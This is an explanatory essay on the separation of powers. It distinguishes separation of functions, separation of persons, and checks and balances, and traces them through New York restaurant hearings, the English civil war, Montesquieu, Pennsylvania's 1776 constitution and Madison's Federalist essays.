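# Separation of functions, separation of persons, and checks and balances: three ideals and how they fare under AI administration

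## What the phrase "separation of powers" covers

The separation of powers is a doctrine about how to organise a government. In its most familiar form, a legislature makes the law, an executive carries it out and courts settle disputes under it, so that no single body does all three. It became a theory in its own right in seventeenth-century England, when civil war had made the older ideal of a mixed constitution, with king, nobles and commoners restraining one another, seem outdated. Montesquieu, the French political writer, made it famous in 1748, and American and French revolutionaries wrote versions of it into their constitutions. Under Article 16 of France's Declaration of the Rights of Man (1789), a society without it has no constitution.

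Writers who use the phrase "separation of powers" disagree about what it means. In *The Constitutional Separation of Powers*, the constitutional lawyer Aileen Kavanagh finds it used for a set of mutually exclusive functions, a ban on holding two offices, the immunity of one branch from interference by another, and a scheme of interlocking checks. Some of these meanings conflict. A president's veto over legislation, for example, is a model of the doctrine understood as checks but violates the doctrine understood as non-interference.

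Naming three ideals separately clears up most of the confusion about the phrase "separation of powers." Separation of functions means that making rules, carrying them out and judging disputes under them are distinct tasks, each with its own institution. Separation of persons means that nobody belongs to more than one branch at the same time. Checks and balances are powers that let each institution block, delay or undo what another does.

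### A rule, an inspection and a hearing

Restaurant inspections in New York City illustrate the three functions. The city's Board of Health keeps a general food-safety code for restaurants, which owners can read before anyone accuses them of a violation. Health department inspectors enforce the code. Every food business receives at least one unannounced visit a year, according to guidance from the city's Office of Administrative Trials and Hearings (OATH), and each violation carries points that rise with the danger to the public. On 3 July 2018, CityLand reported, an inspector visited Anjappar, an Indian restaurant on Lexington Avenue, while the kitchen was busy with a large order, and saw about eight pounds of cooked chicken near a working stove. The visit led to five summonses and $900 in penalties.

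An owner who disagrees with the inspector can ask for a hearing, where the city has to show that its version of the facts is more likely than not true, and a hearing officer decides. OATH does not inspect kitchens or write summonses, according to the city's guide for firms, NYC Business' *Administrative Hearings Held at OATH's Hearings Division*, and it is separate from the agencies that do.

All the bodies in this example belong to the city's administration, and none is a legislature or an ordinary court. The mayor appoints the chief judge who runs OATH, according to OATH's *§6-01 Definitions Specific to this Chapter*. Yet making the rule, inspecting and holding the hearing are still three separate acts, done by different people. Functions can therefore be separate without being divided among a legislature, an executive and the courts.

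### Vile's pure doctrine

The standard definition comes from the political scientist M. J. C. Vile (1998), in *Doctrine of the Separation of Powers*. Vile described a "pure doctrine", free of neighbouring theories, as a benchmark for measuring actual writers and constitutions. On this doctrine, political liberty requires a government of three branches, legislature, executive and judiciary, each of which "must be confined to the exercise of its own function". No individual may belong to two branches at once. The doctrine holds that under these conditions each branch will check the others and no single group will control the state. Vile admitted that hardly anyone had held the doctrine in so extreme a form and that even fewer had practised it.

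Vile tried to state the doctrine of separation of powers without the word "power" because he had found writers using it in at least five senses: the ability to get one's way by force or persuasion, the legal authority to act, a function, a branch of government, and the people who staff a branch. A writer who discusses "separating the powers" can switch between these senses without the reader noticing.

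The pure doctrine has four elements, and some can hold when others fail. The first is separate agencies. Vile thought that these limit power a little even when their members and functions overlap, because an institution develops its own procedures, professional habits and interests. He contrasted this with the totalitarian state, whose rulers work constantly to stop any part of the state from developing interests of its own.

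The idea of separate functions starts from the factual claim that every government, even one run by a single person, has to make rules, apply them and judge disputes. It adds a recommendation that each function should belong only to its proper branch. These functions differ from what Vile calls the tasks of government, such as building roads or keeping the peace, because any of those tasks may involve all three functions.

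Kavanagh objects to the recommendation that each branch perform only one function. Courts write rules for their own procedure, legislatures punish contempt, and ministers issue regulations that bind like statutes. A legislature that puts the words "reasonable care" into a statute knowingly leaves judges to decide what the words require. She would therefore let functions overlap and give each institution a distinct role: judges may develop the law gradually from existing materials, while a legislature may break with all earlier law. Her objection is strong against limiting each branch to one function, but weaker against the distinction between the functions themselves, which she needs to describe the overlap.

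The pure doctrine also requires separate persons, because agencies with distinct functions can still share the same staff. One committee could write the food code on Monday, inspect kitchens on Tuesday and hear appeals on Wednesday, acting as a different agency each day. The pure doctrine rules this out, however scrupulous the committee. Vile calls the separation of persons the doctrine's most dramatic feature and observes that people often loosely take it for the whole doctrine.

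The last element is the check, where Vile finds the greatest theoretical difficulty. The pure doctrine contains only what he calls a "negative" check, in which the mere existence of several bodies, each with its own function, is supposed to keep power from gathering in one place. The bodies do not act on one another, since that would be interference, so the doctrine forbids encroachment but provides no remedy for it. If New York's inspectors began to close restaurants and seize the takings without waiting for a hearing, the hearing office would still have its own staff and function, but nothing in the pure doctrine would give it the means to make the inspectors stop.

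Constitution-makers have usually remedied this by adding positive checks, such as a president's power to veto bills or a legislature's power to impeach and remove officials. These checks let one branch take a limited part in another's function, so they depart from the pure doctrine in order to serve its purpose. Kavanagh accepts this departure. Following James Madison, who defended the US Constitution in the *Federalist* essays, she argues that written limits will not stop officials determined to cross them, and that checks protect the separation.

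The result is a partial separation, which Vile insists can still be important. When functions are partly separated, the basic division is primary and the controls are secondary. A president who can veto bills has some share in legislation, but a much smaller share than the legislature's. Eighteenth-century English theorists had another version, in which several bodies shared lawmaking while the other functions stayed strictly apart. When persons are partly separated, some people may sit in two branches, but the branches never have identical membership. In parliamentary government, for example, ministers are also members of the legislature. Vile asks how many people may overlap, who they are, and what authority they have. He gives no threshold at which the overlap becomes so large that the doctrine ceases to matter, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

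### Waldron's three principles and Sunstein's six

Vile's fourth element combines two ideas, that the branches are different and that they restrain one another. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2013), in *Separation of Powers in Thought and Practice*, thinks this muddies a definition that was becoming clear. He distinguishes three principles that usually appear together. The separation of powers, strictly speaking, separates the functions of government from one another. The division of power aims to keep any one person, group or agency from having too much power. Checks and balances require one institution to agree to another's actions, or allow it to veto them.

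The ideals differ on whether it matters which powers go to which body. Someone who worries only about concentrated power can accept any division of it, and Kavanagh points out that a state could meet that worry by handing out powers at random. Someone who wants only checks can accept a body that is half court and half commission, because its veto works as well as a pure court's. For both of them, in Waldron's words, "what matters is the dispersal or the checking, not the taxonomy". Anyone who cares about the separation of functions thinks the taxonomy is essential, and would count an arrangement that spreads power widely but mixes law-making with judging as a failure.

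Conversely, functions can be separate while power is lopsided. A legislature might be supreme over every other body, yet never prosecute anyone or decide a case. Waldron sees no breach of the separation of functions here, though an advocate of dividing power would object. As he reads it, the principle also allows a legislature to hand rule-making to an administrative agency, so long as the agency keeps that work separate from enforcement and adjudication, in procedure and as far as possible in institutions. New York's food code meets that standard tolerably well. Someone who reads the US Constitution as letting only Congress legislate would object to a federal agency set up the same way, but the objection would rest on that document rather than on the general ideal.

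Waldron does not list separation of persons as its own principle. He praises the tradition for insisting on separate personnel as well as separate institutions, but he treats this as part of keeping functions apart. The committee with three letterheads is a reason to list separation of persons on its own. Division of power, by contrast, is an aim rather than an arrangement, and each of the three ideals may serve it.

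Waldron distinguishes several ideals within the phrase "separation of powers". The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein subdivides a single ideal in *The Separation of Powers Is a They, Not an It* (2025), arguing that the separation of powers in American law covers six propositions, each with its own justification.

| Proposition | Sunstein's main ground for it |
|---|---|
| The legislature may not exercise executive power | Prosecutors decide separately whether to enforce a law, which gives citizens a second layer of protection |
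| The legislature may not exercise judicial power | Legislators who voted for a statute are unlikely to find it unconstitutional |
| The executive may not exercise legislative power | Officials should need permission from an accountable, deliberating body before they act |
| The executive may not exercise judicial power | Officials would judge the legality of their own regulations |
| The courts may not exercise legislative power | Judges lack both democratic accountability and the information that law-making needs |
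| The courts may not exercise executive power | Judges are not answerable to voters and lack the expertise to write technical regulations |

Because the six propositions rest on different grounds, one can allow exceptions while another does not. The American executive judges individual cases every day through agencies such as the Social Security Administration, under the supervision of the courts, but American courts do not bring prosecutions. Sunstein adds that the propositions have nothing to do with checks and balances. The US Constitution combines them with checks and balances, which requires exceptions, such as the Senate acting as a court when it tries an impeached official. The propositions also do not require a separation of persons. They would allow a minister to hold a seat in parliament, though Sunstein sets parliamentary systems aside.

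### Worth having for its own sake, or for its results

Sunstein's table of reasons is also a set of predictions about how prosecutors, legislators and judges are likely to behave. He acknowledges that if the executive were lazy, or beholden to organised interests, citizens might be better off with a legislature that enforced its own laws. He still thinks all six propositions are an excellent bet in most times and places, and he cites Germany as a warning. In March 1933 the Enabling Act transferred legislative power to Hitler's government. In June 1934 Hitler ordered the murder of hundreds of people, and the jurist Carl Schmitt defended the killings by arguing that a true leader is always also a judge.

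A defence of this kind gives the separation of powers instrumental value, meaning that it is worth having for what it brings about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* defines intrinsic value as the value that a thing has "in itself" or "for its own sake". Many constitutional lawyers deny that institutions have intrinsic value. *Libertarian Separation of Powers* states that constitutional structures "are not valued for their own sake" and that a design succeeds only if it produces goods such as liberty, welfare or democratic government.

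A third possibility, between these two, is that a thing has value as part of a larger good. A telephone line is a means to a conversation, so another device could replace it, but listening is part of the conversation, which couldn't happen without it. The restaurant hearing could have value as a means or as a part. It may matter because hearing officers catch inspectors' mistakes, in which case a city with infallible inspectors could abolish it. Or it may matter because giving the owner a say before the city takes her money is part of treating her with respect, in which case it would matter even if inspectors were infallible.

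Waldron's case for separating functions is mostly of the second sort. He argues that government treats people with more respect when it makes a general rule and then holds a hearing before any enforcement, a sequence he calls articulated governance. He writes of a separation with "intrinsic grounds", but he explains those grounds through liberty, dignity and respect, so "part of a larger good" describes his position better than "good in itself". Madison gives less support to the view that separation is good in itself than his words first suggest. He wrote that "No political truth is certainly of greater intrinsic value" than the maxim that the three departments should be separate, but he immediately defended the maxim by the danger of tyranny, which is an argument from results.

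The legal philosopher Alon Harel has made a bolder claim about a related subject, that constitutions and judicial review are necessary constituents of a just society and have value beyond their effects. *On the value of constitutions and judicial review*, a critique of Harel, agrees that their value is more than instrumental but argues that they are only contingent constituents, since some just societies might do without them. Defenders of separate functions face the same difficulty, because a hearing could be part of respectful rule in New York without being a necessary part of it everywhere.

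The usual arguments for separation of persons and for checks and balances are instrumental, in that they defend these ideals by their results. A veto, for example, is valuable because it can block bad proposals. Such arguments need evidence from governments that have one ideal without another, and history offers many. This evidence is always ambiguous, because a government without separate courts generally lacks other things too, and any of these gaps may have caused its misrule. We can still compare governments by asking which of the three ideals each one had, which it lacked, and how the people living under it fared.

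## England, 1642 to 1660, and Montesquieu's account of it

Between 1642 and 1660 England lost its mixed constitution, tried a separation of functions in its place, and then restored the mixed constitution. Greek and Roman writers had recommended mixing the orders of society in government. By the 1640s English writers routinely described their own government this way, with the king as the monarchy, the House of Lords as the aristocracy and the House of Commons as the democracy. *Constitutionalism and the Separation of Powers* (Vile, 1998) reports that Sir Robert Filmer, the theory's strongest opponent, wrote in 1648 that even "the meanest man of the multitude" could recite it.

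### The king's answer

The best-known statement of the theory is in Charles I's *His Majesties Answer to the Nineteen Propositions of Both Houses of Parliament* (1642). Charles had left London that January, and on 1 June Parliament published nineteen demands. It wanted him to appoint ministers, chief judges and commanders of forts only with the approval of both Houses. The Houses would also approve his children's guardians and marriages, and decide whether new peers could vote. Charles published the demands with his reply in *Propositions Made by Both Houses of Parliament*, and protested that such terms would leave him "but the outside, but the Picture, but the signe of a King". Two moderate advisers, Sir John Colepeper and Viscount Falkland, wrote the reply for him, and the editor of a modern reprint is not sure that Charles read the famous passage.

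That passage begins with the strengths and weaknesses of three kinds of government. Monarchy unites a nation against invasion and revolt but decays into tyranny. Aristocracy brings the ablest people together to give counsel but breeds faction. Democracy gives liberty, and the courage and industry that come with it, but also brings tumult and violence. The king maintained that earlier generations had mixed the three in England, and that the country would enjoy the benefits of all of them "as long as the balance hangs even between the three states".

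The balance worked mainly through legislation, because a bill needed the free consent of King, Lords and Commons. If the Commons passed a bill to confiscate the peers' estates, the Lords or the king could reject it. Each of the three also had its own powers. The king governed under the laws, making war and peace, choosing ministers and judges, creating peers and granting pardons. Only the Commons could propose taxes or impeach royal servants who broke the law, even those acting on the king's orders. The Lords had judicial power, which made them, in the words of Charles I, "an excellent screen and bank between the prince and people".

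The mixed constitution of 1642 already contained some division of labour. But the king, the peers and the commoners held their parts because of their place in society, and the peers who judged also voted on every law. Most surprisingly, Charles conceded that he was one of the three estates, where an older view had counted the bishops among them and set the king above all three.

Parliament's supporters went further and attacked the king's right to refuse bills. In 1643 Philip Hunton, one of the ablest of them, suggested that the king suspend his veto for the time being. In 1647 the Commons resolved that the king's office obliged him to assent to whatever laws the two Houses judged good for the kingdom. A king who must assent can no longer check the two Houses, so the mixed constitution was failing some time before anyone abolished it.

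### A Parliament that also judged

As well as making laws, the Long Parliament, which fought and won the civil war against Charles I, ran the country through committees that confiscated property, summoned people and dealt with them summarily. Charles had already asked the Houses in 1642 to leave cases that belonged in the ordinary courts to those courts. By the end of the decade, some of Parliament's former supporters were making the same complaint.

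John Lilburne, a leader of the radical Leveller movement, had clashed with the committees. In a petition of 1648 he asked that neither the Commons nor any committee decide a case that an ordinary court could hear. A year later he wrote that the House had never been "betrusted with a Law executing power, but only with a Law making power" (quoted in Vile). He accepted that Parliament could set up courts, provided that no member of the House sat in them as a judge and that their authority did not single out particular people. He therefore wanted a separation of persons as well as of functions.

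Some royalists agreed with him. *The Royalists Defence* (1648), probably written by a lawyer named Charles Dallison, assigned governing to the king, expounding the law to the judges and making new law to Parliament, and predicted arbitrary rule as soon as anyone united the three. It still gave the king a share in legislation, so it did not fully separate the three tasks. The idea of dividing government by task thus arose on both sides of the war, while England still had a king and a House of Lords, among people who had seen an assembly punish its enemies.

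The execution of Charles I and the abolition of the House of Lords in 1649 removed two of the three orders from the government. No other order could now veto the decisions of the Commons, and the theory of the mixed constitution offered no other check. Anyone who wanted to restrain the Commons had to base the argument on what kind of work an assembly should do.

### The Instrument of Government and its defenders

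In 1653, after the army had dissolved the Parliament, England received its first written constitution, the Instrument of Government, which made Oliver Cromwell Lord Protector. The Protector held the executive power, assisted by a council. He could delay a bill for twenty days, after which Parliament could declare it law without his consent, so his power was much weaker than a royal veto. Parliaments were to assemble every three years even if he failed to summon them, and they had a say in choosing the great officers of state, but they could not alter the constitution's fundamentals.

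The separation was incomplete. The Protector could issue ordinances between sittings of Parliament, which in practice let him rule without its prior consent. Members of Parliament could also sit on the council, as did Major-General John Lambert, whom historians usually credit as the Instrument's main author.

The official defence, *A True State of the Case of the Commonwealth*, appeared in 1654. Contemporaries attributed it to Marchamont Nedham, a journalist who, in Vile's judgment, would apparently write for any cause if paid enough. It called the separation of law-making from execution "the grand secret of liberty and good government". The two powers should be kept "flowing in distinct channels, so that they may never meet in one", except in a temporary emergency. Charles had used the same image in 1642 for the opposite purpose, describing his three estates as running "jointly on in their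 proper channel".

The tract of 1654 was aimed mostly at assemblies. It argued that a union of the two powers was bad in one ruler and worse in a Parliament, where a member can escape responsibility by hiding in the crowd. It objected to a recent bill that would have kept Parliament constantly in session. It also applied the argument to the army, since soldiers who both made and enforced the law would be likely to enforce their own will. Nedham repeated the case two years later in *The Excellencie of a Free State*, where the separation is one of several principles of good government.

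The regime found Parliaments troublesome and had an obvious interest in a doctrine that confined them to legislation. The tract does not mention the council's double role. It is important for its theory, which bases a whole government on the division of tasks and appeals to the mixed constitution only briefly, in the last paragraph.

In 1657 a more monarchical constitution replaced the Instrument, and in 1660 the monarchy and the theory of the mixed constitution both returned. Vile traces the government's failure partly to the doctrine, which included no way to resolve a deadlock between Protector and Parliament. That weakness is real, but the 1650s are a poor test of it, because almost any constitution might have failed in a bitterly divided country that had just been through a civil war and whose executive had come to power through the army.

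### What each theory could do alone

The mixed constitution shares one power, the making of law, among several holders, so that no law passes unless all of them agree. The separation of functions instead divides the work of government by kind and gives each kind entirely to one body.

The mixed constitution and the scheme of 1654 also choose the holders of power differently. In England the king and the peers held their parts by birth, and the Commons held theirs as representatives of everyone else. Under the scheme of 1654 people held power because they had been given a task, whatever their rank, so the scheme could serve a republic in a way the mixed constitution could not.

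Each theory responded to a different fear. Charles feared that one order would overpower the others. He foresaw the Commons taking all power and handing it to a small committee, until the common people rose and destroyed every distinction of property and family in "a dark equal chaos of confusion". Lilburne and the 1654 tract warned against letting the people who make the rules also decide whom to punish under them, which can happen without any such upheaval.

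Suppose that king, Lords and Commons all agree to a statute that names one man and condemns him to death. This satisfies the mixed constitution, because no order has imposed its will on another, but it violates the separation of functions, because the lawmakers have tried a case. Now suppose that a few noble families fill the assembly, the magistracies and the courts, and that no individual sits in more than one of them. Functions and persons are both separate, yet the commoners have no way to block what those families decide.

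On its own, the mixed constitution can protect a group that shares in making laws, because the group can block a law that would harm it. It does little for an individual whom all the groups dislike. The separation of functions can protect that individual, and it needs no king or nobility, but it gives no body the power to check the others. Charles Herle, a clergyman who wrote for Parliament's side, raised this problem early in the war when he asked what use it was for the Houses to share in making laws if they had no power to see that anyone carried them out.

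### Why the judges came late

Neither theory left much room for independent courts. Most writers of the time recognised only two functions, legislative and executive, and by "executive" they usually meant what we would call judicial. Ordinary people met the government mainly through courts and the officers who enforced the courts' orders, so executing the law meant above all applying it to cases. In 1656 James Harrington defined the "executive order" in terms of courts, and Nedham described the holders of executive power as those who constantly administered law and justice. Separating execution from legislation, as these writers understood it, therefore took judging away from Parliament but left it with the executive.

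The theory of the mixed constitution had no separate place for judges, because they were not an order of society. King, Lords and Commons filled its three places, and writers who assigned judicial power to one of them usually chose the Lords. The ordinary judges owed their posts to the king. In the Nineteen Propositions, Parliament asked that judges keep their posts during good behaviour, but only judges whom the two Houses had approved. Charles remarked that Parliament wanted this security to begin once "the present turn is served".

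The division of government into three functions emerged slowly. George Lawson, a clergyman writing at the end of the 1650s, distinguished legislative, judicial and executive power, but by executive power he mostly meant carrying out court sentences. The Act of Settlement of 1701 formally made judges independent. Vile observes that even then, English theorists continued to associate the judicial function with the House of Lords.

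### Montesquieu joins the two theories

After 1660 English writers combined the two theories without giving either its full force. King, Lords and Commons still made laws together, and each also had its own functions. John Locke thought that the same people should not both make and execute the laws, but he still gave the king a part in legislation. People still disagreed about how independent the three should be of one another. In 1719 the government's Peerage Bill proposed to fix the House of Lords at 235 members, so that the king could not gain a majority there by creating peers. Its opponents replied that the Lords would then be an aristocracy nobody could restrain, and that the two Houses might have no peaceful way to end a quarrel.

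Montesquieu discussed this English material in a chapter of *De l'Esprit des Loix* (The Spirit of the Laws) in 1748. He named three functions (making laws, carrying out public decisions, and judging crimes and disputes) and assigned them to different people, though he did not use the phrase "separation of powers".

The legislature has two chambers, one for the nobility and one for the people's representatives, which meet separately and can reject each other's bills. A monarch holds the executive power. He can veto legislation but may take no part in framing it, and he decides when the legislature meets and for how long. The legislature may examine how he has carried out its laws, but it may not stop him from acting or put him on trial. It can put his advisers on trial, with the lower chamber accusing them and the upper chamber judging them.

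The noble chamber and the vetoes come from the mixed constitution, and the division of work comes from the theory of the 1650s. Montesquieu's scheme includes all the positive checks that the tract of 1654 lacked, but only between the executive and the legislature. He gave the work of judging to people drawn from the population for short periods, much like juries, who would apply the letter of the law and belong to no class or profession. He made them independent of both other branches, except that the noble chamber could soften a sentence, but he gave them no checks on either one.

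Professional judges sat in England's courts, as Montesquieu knew, so this picture of the country was inaccurate. Some readers have found the pure doctrine in his design, and others have denied that he meant to separate functions at all. Vile reads it as a partial separation, and the veto fits that reading, since the monarch can stop a law but cannot write one.

Montesquieu was vaguer about the separation of persons. He warned that liberty would end if a group chosen from the legislature held the executive power in place of a monarch. But he stated no general rule against one person belonging to two branches, and he did not discuss the bills, familiar in England, that would have kept royal office-holders out of the Commons.

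Montesquieu departed from English writers by placing the king outside a legislature of two chambers and treating the veto as an executive power. Those writers had counted the king as part of Parliament, so that his refusal of a bill was the refusal of one of the three estates. An elected official could hold Montesquieu's kind of veto as well as a king could. The upper chamber was harder to adopt elsewhere, because he had designed it for a nobility.

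## Pennsylvania in 1776 and the United States in 1787

Someone other than a king could hold the veto Montesquieu described, but most of the Americans who wrote state constitutions in 1776 refused to give anyone a veto. They remembered the royal governors, through whom the crown kept disallowing colonial laws long after it had stopped refusing bills in Britain. The new state executives therefore had almost no power beyond enforcing the statutes. Vile counts six states whose constitutions of 1776 and early 1777 rested on a separation of powers and rejected checks and balances to some degree. Pennsylvania's constitution went furthest. It lasted fourteen years, and James Madison drew some of his best evidence from it when he defended a different design for the United States.

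### One house and no veto

Pennsylvania had its own revolution alongside the one against Britain. A largely Quaker ruling class had long dominated the colony with the help of a property qualification for voting. In the summer of 1776 its opponents, encouraged by the Continental Congress, bypassed the old assembly and held a convention, with Benjamin Franklin presiding. The convention finished its constitution on 28 September and proclaimed it without asking the voters to ratify it. The Pennsylvania Historical and Museum Commission's edition of the text, *Pennsylvania Constitution of 1776*, names George Bryan, James Cannon and Franklin as the likely principal authors.

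The convention's supporters objected in principle to checks and balances. In *Common Sense*, published that January, Thomas Paine had argued that institutions that check one another must each be both supreme and subordinate, which he called a "mere absurdity" (Carrington 2025, *The Obscurity Which Reigns*). Philadelphia pamphleteers added that a free people has only one interest, so a second chamber could represent only privilege. A writer in the *Pennsylvania Packet* dismissed the British system as a "patched government" and asked for legislative and executive power to be kept as distinct as possible.

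Pennsylvania's 1776 constitution put legislative power in a single house. Taxpaying freemen elected it every year, and no one could serve more than four years in seven. Executive power went to a council of twelve, elected directly by voters in the city of Philadelphia and the counties. The council could not veto bills or send them back. Assembly members could not sit on the council or hold any other office except in the militia, and supreme court judges could not serve in either body. Instead of a second chamber, the constitution provided for public review of legislation. The assembly had to print every public bill before the final debate and, except in cases of sudden necessity, wait until its next session to pass it.

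Vile finds in Pennsylvania's 1776 constitution the pure doctrine of separate branches, functions and persons with no checks between them. The constitution fits that doctrine closely but not perfectly. The council tried the impeachments that the assembly brought, and each council member was also a justice of the peace. The assembly and the council together chose the council's president. Most importantly, supreme court judges served seven-year terms and depended on the council for reappointment, and the assembly could remove them for misbehaviour at any time. "A.B.", who defended the constitution in the *Pennsylvania Gazette* in 1784, argued that each branch should exercise all the authority that naturally belonged to it, and that where the text had put a power in the wrong place, people should read that power as narrowly as the words allowed.

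### The Council of Censors

The framers foresaw that officials might overstep their authority. Every seven years voters would elect two people from each city and county to a Council of Censors, which would sit for up to a year and examine whether the legislature and the executive had stayed within their powers. Meader's *The Council of Censors*, a history published in 1899, compares the council with the censors of Rome and the ephors of Sparta, both of which Montesquieu and Rousseau had admired. The council could summon witnesses and papers, censure officials, order impeachments and recommend the repeal of laws. It could not annul a law, and it could call a convention to amend the constitution only if two-thirds of all its elected members agreed.

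Pennsylvania's only Council of Censors met in November 1783. Most of its members belonged to a party known as the Republicans, which had opposed the state constitution for years. According to its minutes, the council voted twelve to ten in January 1784 that parts of the constitution were "materially defective". The majority argued in its report that nothing could stop a faction that controlled the single house from passing tyrannical laws. An unchecked legislature could also always take over the executive and judicial powers, leaving the people no remedy short of revolution. Judges could not help, because the assembly could immediately remove any who refused to obey an unconstitutional law. The majority proposed a second chamber, a governor with a veto that two-thirds of each house could override, and judges who served during good behaviour.

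Calling a convention required eighteen votes, and the majority had twelve. The minority replied that the constitution had carried the state through a dangerous war, and that the amendments would create "new and aristocratic ranks" under a governor more powerful than most kings. The majority appealed to the voters, complaining that the ten dissenters represented less than a third of the electorate.

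Over the summer the constitution's supporters, the Radicals, won control of the council through by-elections, with George Bryan among the new members. The Radicals also wrote a report on breaches of the constitution, and this later report made the council famous. They found that the assembly had passed many laws without first printing them for the public, though no emergency required the haste. It had violated the right to trial by jury, taken over executive powers, and changed judges' salaries, which the constitution required to be fixed. It had also often decided cases that belonged to the courts.

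Lilburne had complained of this last practice in England in the 1640s. A Pennsylvanian with a grievance could petition the assembly instead of suing. According to a passage that the US Supreme Court quoted two centuries later in *Plaut v. Spendthrift Farm* (1995), people had come to see the legislature as a "shorter and more certain mode of obtaining relief" than the ordinary process of law, and favour and partiality had decided who got it.

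The Radicals still concluded that the constitution was sound and blamed only the men who had abused it. Vile points out that they had counted only the breaches their opponents committed while in control of the assembly, although the Radicals had also interfered with executive and judicial business. The report is therefore partisan, but its bias makes it more useful as evidence of weakness in the design, because people who wanted to keep the constitution were conceding that an assembly could ignore it.

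### Parchment barriers

Four years later, Madison used the Pennsylvania report in *The Federalist 48*, one of the newspaper essays that he, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay wrote in the winter of 1787–88 to persuade New York to ratify the federal Constitution. He asked whether it is enough to mark the boundaries between departments precisely and then trust to "these parchment barriers". Most of the states had relied on them, he wrote, and as a result legislatures everywhere were drawing power into an "impetuous vortex".

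Madison gave several reasons for expecting the legislature to encroach on the other departments. In a republic, an assembly is confident that the people support it. It is large enough to share the passions of a crowd but small enough to pursue them methodically. Its powers are broad and hard to define, so it can hide an encroachment in a complicated bill, whereas the executive and the courts have narrower roles and are easier to catch when they overstep. The legislature also controls public money, so it strongly influences the pay of everyone in the other departments and, in some states, controls that pay completely.

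Virginia was his other example. Its constitution said that the departments should be separate and that nobody should exercise the powers of more than one. Thomas Jefferson, who had been its governor, reported that the legislature had nonetheless decided disputes that belonged to the courts and was making a habit of directing the executive. The judges and executive officers depended on the legislature for their salaries, and some for their jobs. If they resisted, the legislature could put its decision into a statute, which bound them. Jefferson concluded that "173 despots would surely be as oppressive as one". Separation of persons had survived in Virginia, since legislators could control the judges without becoming judges themselves.

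Madison acknowledged weak points in the Pennsylvania evidence. He allowed that the war explained some of the breaches, though he thought most of them came from a badly designed government. He noted that members of both parties in the Council of Censors had accepted most of the facts. He admitted that the executive had broken the constitution too, but mostly under pressure of war or in line with what the assembly was known to want. He also blamed the size of the executive council, because twelve people who act together feel less responsible than one. That criticism would apply equally to a committee with a veto.

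Madison also thought that the Council of Censors had failed as a remedy. He argued in *Federalist 50* that a review every few years comes too late, because by then the abuses have done their damage or taken root. In Pennsylvania, some of the leading censors had also been active in the branches they were judging. The council split into two fixed parties that opposed each other on every question, however trivial. The recorded votes from January 1784 support this. The same twelve members voted for both the report and the address to the voters, and the nine who opposed the report also opposed the address, joined by a tenth. Madison had never heard that the council's rulings changed what the legislature did.

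The end of the Pennsylvania constitution supports him. According to the state archive's description in POWER Library, the assembly called a convention in 1789, ignoring the procedure that reserved this power to the Council of Censors. The new constitution of 1790 added a second chamber and a governor with a veto, and abolished the Council.

French revolutionaries tried strict separation twice on a larger scale. The constitution of 1791 set a single-chamber assembly beside a king who chose his ministers from outside the assembly. The king could delay a law through two further legislatures but could not dissolve the assembly, and the assembly could prosecute his ministers but not dismiss them. When Louis XVI vetoed measures against émigrés and rebellious priests, neither side had a lawful way to end the quarrel. In August 1792, less than a year after the constitution took effect, an armed crowd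 stormed his palace and the assembly suspended him. The constitution of 1795 divided the legislature into two councils and gave executive power to a Directory of five, who had no veto and could not dissolve the councils. In September 1797, after royalists had won seats, three of the directors broke the deadlock by using troops to purge the councils. In May 1798 the government annulled the elections of more than a hundred left-wing deputies. The councils forced directors out of office in June 1799, and that November Napoleon Bonaparte overthrew the regime. War and revolution would have strained any constitution in those years, but a right to call early elections or dismiss ministers would at least have given the losing side a lawful option to try before resorting to force.

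### The whole power and the partial share

The Constitution that Madison was defending gave the president a veto, let the Senate try impeachments and required the Senate's consent to appointments and treaties. Critics said this violated the maxim that the three departments should be separate. In *Federalist No. 47*, Madison agreed that gathering all legislative, executive and judicial power in the same hands was "the very definition of tyranny", but he denied that the maxim required the departments to be entirely separate.

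Madison based his argument on Montesquieu, whom both sides cited. Montesquieu had taken the British constitution as his model of political liberty, and in Britain the departments were far from wholly separate. The king could refuse bills and appointed the judges, and the House of Lords tried impeachments and heard final appeals. Madison concluded that Montesquieu must have meant that liberty ends when the same hands hold the whole power of two departments, not when one department has a share in another's acts. He then went through the state constitutions and found that even those that declared separation most firmly mixed the departments' powers. Massachusetts forbade each department to exercise the powers of the others, yet its governor had a veto and its senate tried impeachments.

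Madison's conclusion about Montesquieu is more persuasive than his method. British practice is an uncertain guide to what Montesquieu meant, because the England he described was partly imaginary. But the veto and the trial of ministers in Montesquieu's own scheme support Madison's conclusion without relying on British practice.

The test of whether the same hands hold the whole of two powers is also weak, since a legislature that decided half of all lawsuits would pass it. Madison needed a further argument to show that partial mixtures would keep the departments apart, because they might just as easily be the first step towards merging them. He had promised one in Federalist 48, where he claimed that departments would not stay separate in practice unless each had some constitutional control over the others, and he supplied it in Federalist 51.

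### Ambition against ambition

Federalist 51 starts from the premise that written boundaries do not hold and that neither appeals to the people nor periodic reviews can enforce them. The remaining possibility is to design the government so that its parts keep one another in their places.

Madison argued that each department needs a will of its own, so its members should depend as little as possible on the other departments for their appointment and pay. Followed strictly, this principle would require the people to elect the members of every department, including judges. Madison accepted an exception for judges because their work requires special qualifications and because permanent tenure soon ends their sense of dependence on whoever appointed them.

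Independence alone would leave the departments like Virginia's, separate on paper but unable to defend themselves. So Madison added that the people who run each department must have the "constitutional means and personal motives" to resist encroachment by the others. The means are powers such as the veto, and the motive is ambition. An official who wants to be important will defend the importance of the office, so the design does not depend on virtue. Madison wrote that elections are the main control on government, but that experience had taught the need for "auxiliary precautions."

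The departments cannot all have the same means of defense, because in a republic the legislature is the strongest. Madison would weaken it by dividing it into two houses, elected by different methods and connected as little as their shared work allows. He would also strengthen the executive, but he had doubts about an absolute veto, which a president might be too timid to use on ordinary occasions and might abuse on extraordinary ones. He preferred a link between the president and the Senate, the weaker house, so that senators would have some reason to defend the president's rights without giving up their own. He also expected protection from outside the national government. The states would compete with it for power, and a large country would contain too many interests for a majority to combine easily against a minority.

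Most of the resulting checks lend one branch a piece of another's function.

| Check in the US Constitution | Who uses it | Function it borrows |
|---|---|---|
| Veto, which two-thirds of each house can override | President | Making law |
| Casting vote in the Senate | Vice president | Making law |
| Consent to treaties and senior appointments | Senate | Executing law and conducting foreign affairs |
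| Bringing an impeachment | House of Representatives | Prosecuting, which is normally executive work |
| Trying an impeachment | Senate | Judging |
| Pardon | President | Judging, since it lifts a court's sentence |
| Refusing to apply an unconstitutional statute | Courts | None, according to Hamilton; making law, according to critics |

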